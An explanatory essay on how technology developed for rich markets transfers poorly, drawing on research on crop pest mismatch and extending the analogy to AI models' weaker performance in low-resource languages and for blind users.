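The corn rootworm costs American farmers $2 billion a year, according to an article by CGIAR, an international agricultural research network. Seed companies have responded with maize genetically modified to be toxic specifically to rootworms. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa face a different pest, the maize stalk borer, which destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize each year. Moscona and Sastry (2022) note in *Inappropriate Technology* that the modified varieties work less well against the stalk borer.

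Suppose, with invented numbers, that two farmers would each harvest 100 bags of maize without pests. The one in Iowa loses 15 bags to rootworms, and the one in Kenya loses 10 to stalk borers. A new seed prevents 80% of rootworm damage but only 10% of stalk-borer damage, so the Iowan gains 12 bags and the Kenyan gains one. If larger American harvests then lower the price from $10 to $9.50 a bag, the Kenyan's income falls from $900 to about $865, even though the new seed increased her harvest. A Kenyan family that buys its maize would gain from the lower price.

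### Pests, patents and seeds

Moscona and Sastry looked for this pattern in agriculture worldwide. They combined records of patents, new plant varieties and harvests with a database of where crop pests and diseases live and which plants they attack. A third of the patents they examined name at least one pest, and patents focus heavily on pests found in rich countries that do a lot of research.

For each crop and each pair of countries, the researchers calculated a mismatch score, from 0 if the crop faces the same pests in both countries to 1 if it faces entirely different ones. In a simple version of the score, if maize has ten pests in each country and four are the same, the mismatch is 0.6. Two countries can be well matched for wheat but badly matched for maize, so the researchers could compare crops within the same pair of countries. This rules out explanations, such as distance or culture,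 that affect every crop equally.

An international registry of protected plant varieties records where breeders introduced each variety and which countries it reached later. On the most cautious estimate, differences in pests between countries reduced these transfers by 30% for the median crop and pair of countries. Only differences from the three countries that produced the most new varieties of a crop had a detectable effect, and that effect was large.

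Pest mismatch also affects what farmers grow. A country produces 0.43 standard deviations less of a crop when its mismatch with the leading research countries is one standard deviation higher for that crop. In the latest version of the paper, Moscona and Sastry (2025) combine such estimates with an economic model and conclude that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries, so most of the differences must have other causes.

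### Doubts about the estimate

Moscona and Sastry tested whether places with unfamiliar pests might simply be bad places to grow the crop. The estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for the yield each place could achieve given its geography, or, separately, for a large set of ecological conditions. They also repeated the analysis using mismatch with every other country in turn, and the effects centred on zero for countries that do not lead in research.

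During the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, breeders shifted their work towards certain tropical regions. Farmers then adopted more new varieties, and grew more of the crops concerned, in places whose pests resembled those around the new breeding centres. This suggests that unsuitable land was not the whole problem, because moving the research changed where production increased.

The pest records are less reliable. In *Economic and physical determinants of the global distributions of crop pests*, Bebber, Holmes and colleagues (2014) found that richer countries report more pests, probably because they are better at detecting them. If every country were as rich per person as the United States, each would report about 205 more pests. Bebber, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Many unreported crop pests and pathogens are probably already present*, predict large numbers of unrecorded pests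 in China, India and southern Brazil.

If a country has not recorded a pest it shares with the United States, the two will look more mismatched than they are. This would distort comparisons between crops if the country overlooked more pests on some crops than on others. Scientists may pay less attention to crops the country hardly grows, in which case low production would cause the apparent mismatch, rather than mismatch causing low production. The comparison with other countries is some evidence against this, because missing records should raise a country's apparent mismatch with them too.

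The size of the total loss is much less certain than the existence of the effect. CGIAR's April 2022 article gives Moscona and Sastry's estimate of the loss in world agricultural productivity as 41%, but by November their paper put it at 58%. The later figure comes from a comparison they call "intentionally extreme", between the real world and one in which knowledge about every pest is as advanced as knowledge about the pests of leading research countries. Productivity in that world would be 2.4 times its present level, while a 41% loss would imply 1.7 times.

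### Redirecting research

If the hypothesis is right, somebody has to pay for research on the neglected conditions as well as remove barriers to adoption. CGIAR's article reports an estimate that African farmers would use new varieties 14% more if researchers took their pests into account. Moscona and Sastry also calculate that the growth of research in Brazil, Russia, India and China will, on balance, help the world's least productive countries.

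Different groups' needs can also become more alike without any change in who pays. As the climate warms, pests should spread towards the poles, and rich and poor countries may share more of them. Moscona and Sastry suggest that research on these shared pests could offset some of the damage higher temperatures do to harvests.

Mismatch occurs within countries too. A researcher argues on the World Bank's Development Impact blog that it matters most where seed developers face little competition, because nobody then drives unsuitable seeds off the market.

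### AI in languages other than English

A general-purpose AI model may spread its benefits more widely than a seed, because it learns from text in many languages. But English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, while Fijian and Dzongkha each make up about 0.0001%, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026).

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate a model's command of a language from its knowledge of a place. It uses more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, which GPT-5.5 translated into English. A model that can answer a question only in English has trouble with the original language, while one that fails in both probably lacks the knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across languages. The last two columns cover questions in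 the original language, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, English translation | Widely documented regional facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B (open) | 67.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
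| Llama 3.1-70B (open) | 54.5 | 59.2 | 65.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (open) | 34.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 | 29.5 |

The strongest models did better in the original language than in English, while most of the open models did worse. Faulty translation may explain part of the strongest models' better results in the original language, since they also did better in it on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the right answer is the same in every country. But the results give no sign that the strongest models struggle with the original languages on average.

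Progress carried over less well to local knowledge. Every model did worse on facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk practices and traditional instruments, than on widely documented facts about a region. The average drop for the four commercial models tested was 14.5 points. The local questions may also be harder for other reasons, but developers who train mostly on widely available text would expect this weakness.

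### Whether the language gap is closing

Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English texts into 29 languages and back. Translation quality closely tracked each language's share of web text (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share). Still, the average score in low-resource languages, those with little text to learn from, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases. But most models did little better than chance at spotting difficult grammatical errors.

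Larger models do not always have smaller gaps between languages. Romanou and colleagues found that the advantage of English over the original language shrank from 5.7 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.8 in the largest, but grew from 4.6 points in the smaller Apertus model to 5.4 in the larger. They found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap in open models generally. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Gemma 3 models stayed close to chance on its direct measure of linguistic ability in the least-resourced languages.

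*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five recent models with the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest in English but also had the largest gap between English and the other languages.

For someone who speaks only Zulu, however, a model's score in Zulu matters more than the gap between its Zulu and English scores. On the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), general-purpose commercial models averaged between 79% and 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or medically specialised model averaged more than 60%. The three medical models scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower in these languages than in better-resourced ones. These scores are for models working alone, though, and members of the public in the British medical trial got far less help from chatbots than such scores would suggest.

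Some measured gaps between languages come from the tests themselves. On one test that models solved almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French, a language with plenty of training text, and scores in French were sometimes lower than in Swahili. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) finds that translation errors and details of the evaluation can inflate such differences.

Where a gap exists, users may not notice it. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Accuracy was 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but the answers were still fluent. Telling the models to reason in English and then translate their answers improved some models by 2.2 to 4.3 points and did not help others.

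### General models and blind users

Many blind people have switched from specialised devices to phone apps. The app Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers and now also offers AI descriptions of photographs. It has more than 750,000 blind and low-vision users, according to *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app for two weeks in late 2024. The app sent their photographs to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with a short instruction to describe each one in a sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. The researchers had run a similar study with an older model made for captioning images.

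| Measure | Older captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate descriptions | 32% | 91.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.76 | 4.13 |

The two studies defined accuracy differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison, but it suggests a large improvement for people who were not the model's main intended users. Participants used the app to keep watch on a guide dog while exercising, and one asked about his own clay sculptures to learn how a sighted person would see them.

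The app was less reliable when people asked follow-up questions, as they did in 68% of cases. It answered 22.2% of these questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. The error rate was higher, at 34.6%, for questions about text and graphics. Some errors were dangerous and hard to notice, such as giving a medication dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Blind users may be asking because they can't check the label themselves, so the same error rate can do more harm to them than to the sighted customers who make up most of the market.

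Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. All of them had experience with such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. *Say It My Way* notes that blind users often develop their own ways of checking what an AI tells them. The diary study didn't test what participants would have managed without the app, so it doesn't strictly measure how much the app helped. Newer models may also read labels better.

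Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend training models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. This would direct research at blind users' own needs, as the Green Revolution directed it at the needs of some tropical farmers.

Other people's use of a general model can also hurt disabled people. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when researchers added disability-related achievements, such as leadership awards and scholarships. An employer who used GPT-4 to sort applications might save time but put disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

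### What carries over

A gain made for one group helps another to the extent that both groups share the problem it solves. A kettle looks much the same in a blind person's photograph as in anyone else's, and an equation has the same solution in Zulu as in English. A developer who makes a model better at recognizing objects or solving equations for its main customers therefore also improves it for blind people and Zulu speakers. But a way to kill rootworms doesn't help a farmer whose fields have only stalk borers.

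The effort needed to adapt the technology also matters. GPT-4o needed only a few sentences of instruction to produce useful descriptions for blind people, while developing a new variety of maize takes breeders, test fields and suitable genetic material. But instructions can only help a model use what it has already learned. They can't supply the name of a folk instrument that hardly anyone has written about, and they may not stop a model from misreading a pill bottle.

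Fixing those weaknesses requires collecting new data or training the model on new tasks. AI developers have the same reason as seed companies to do this first for their largest markets. Burkert and colleagues put ten languages, including English, Polish and Arabic, in a top group for which every major AI company does dedicated training and testing. Tagalog, with about 80 million speakers, is not in that group.
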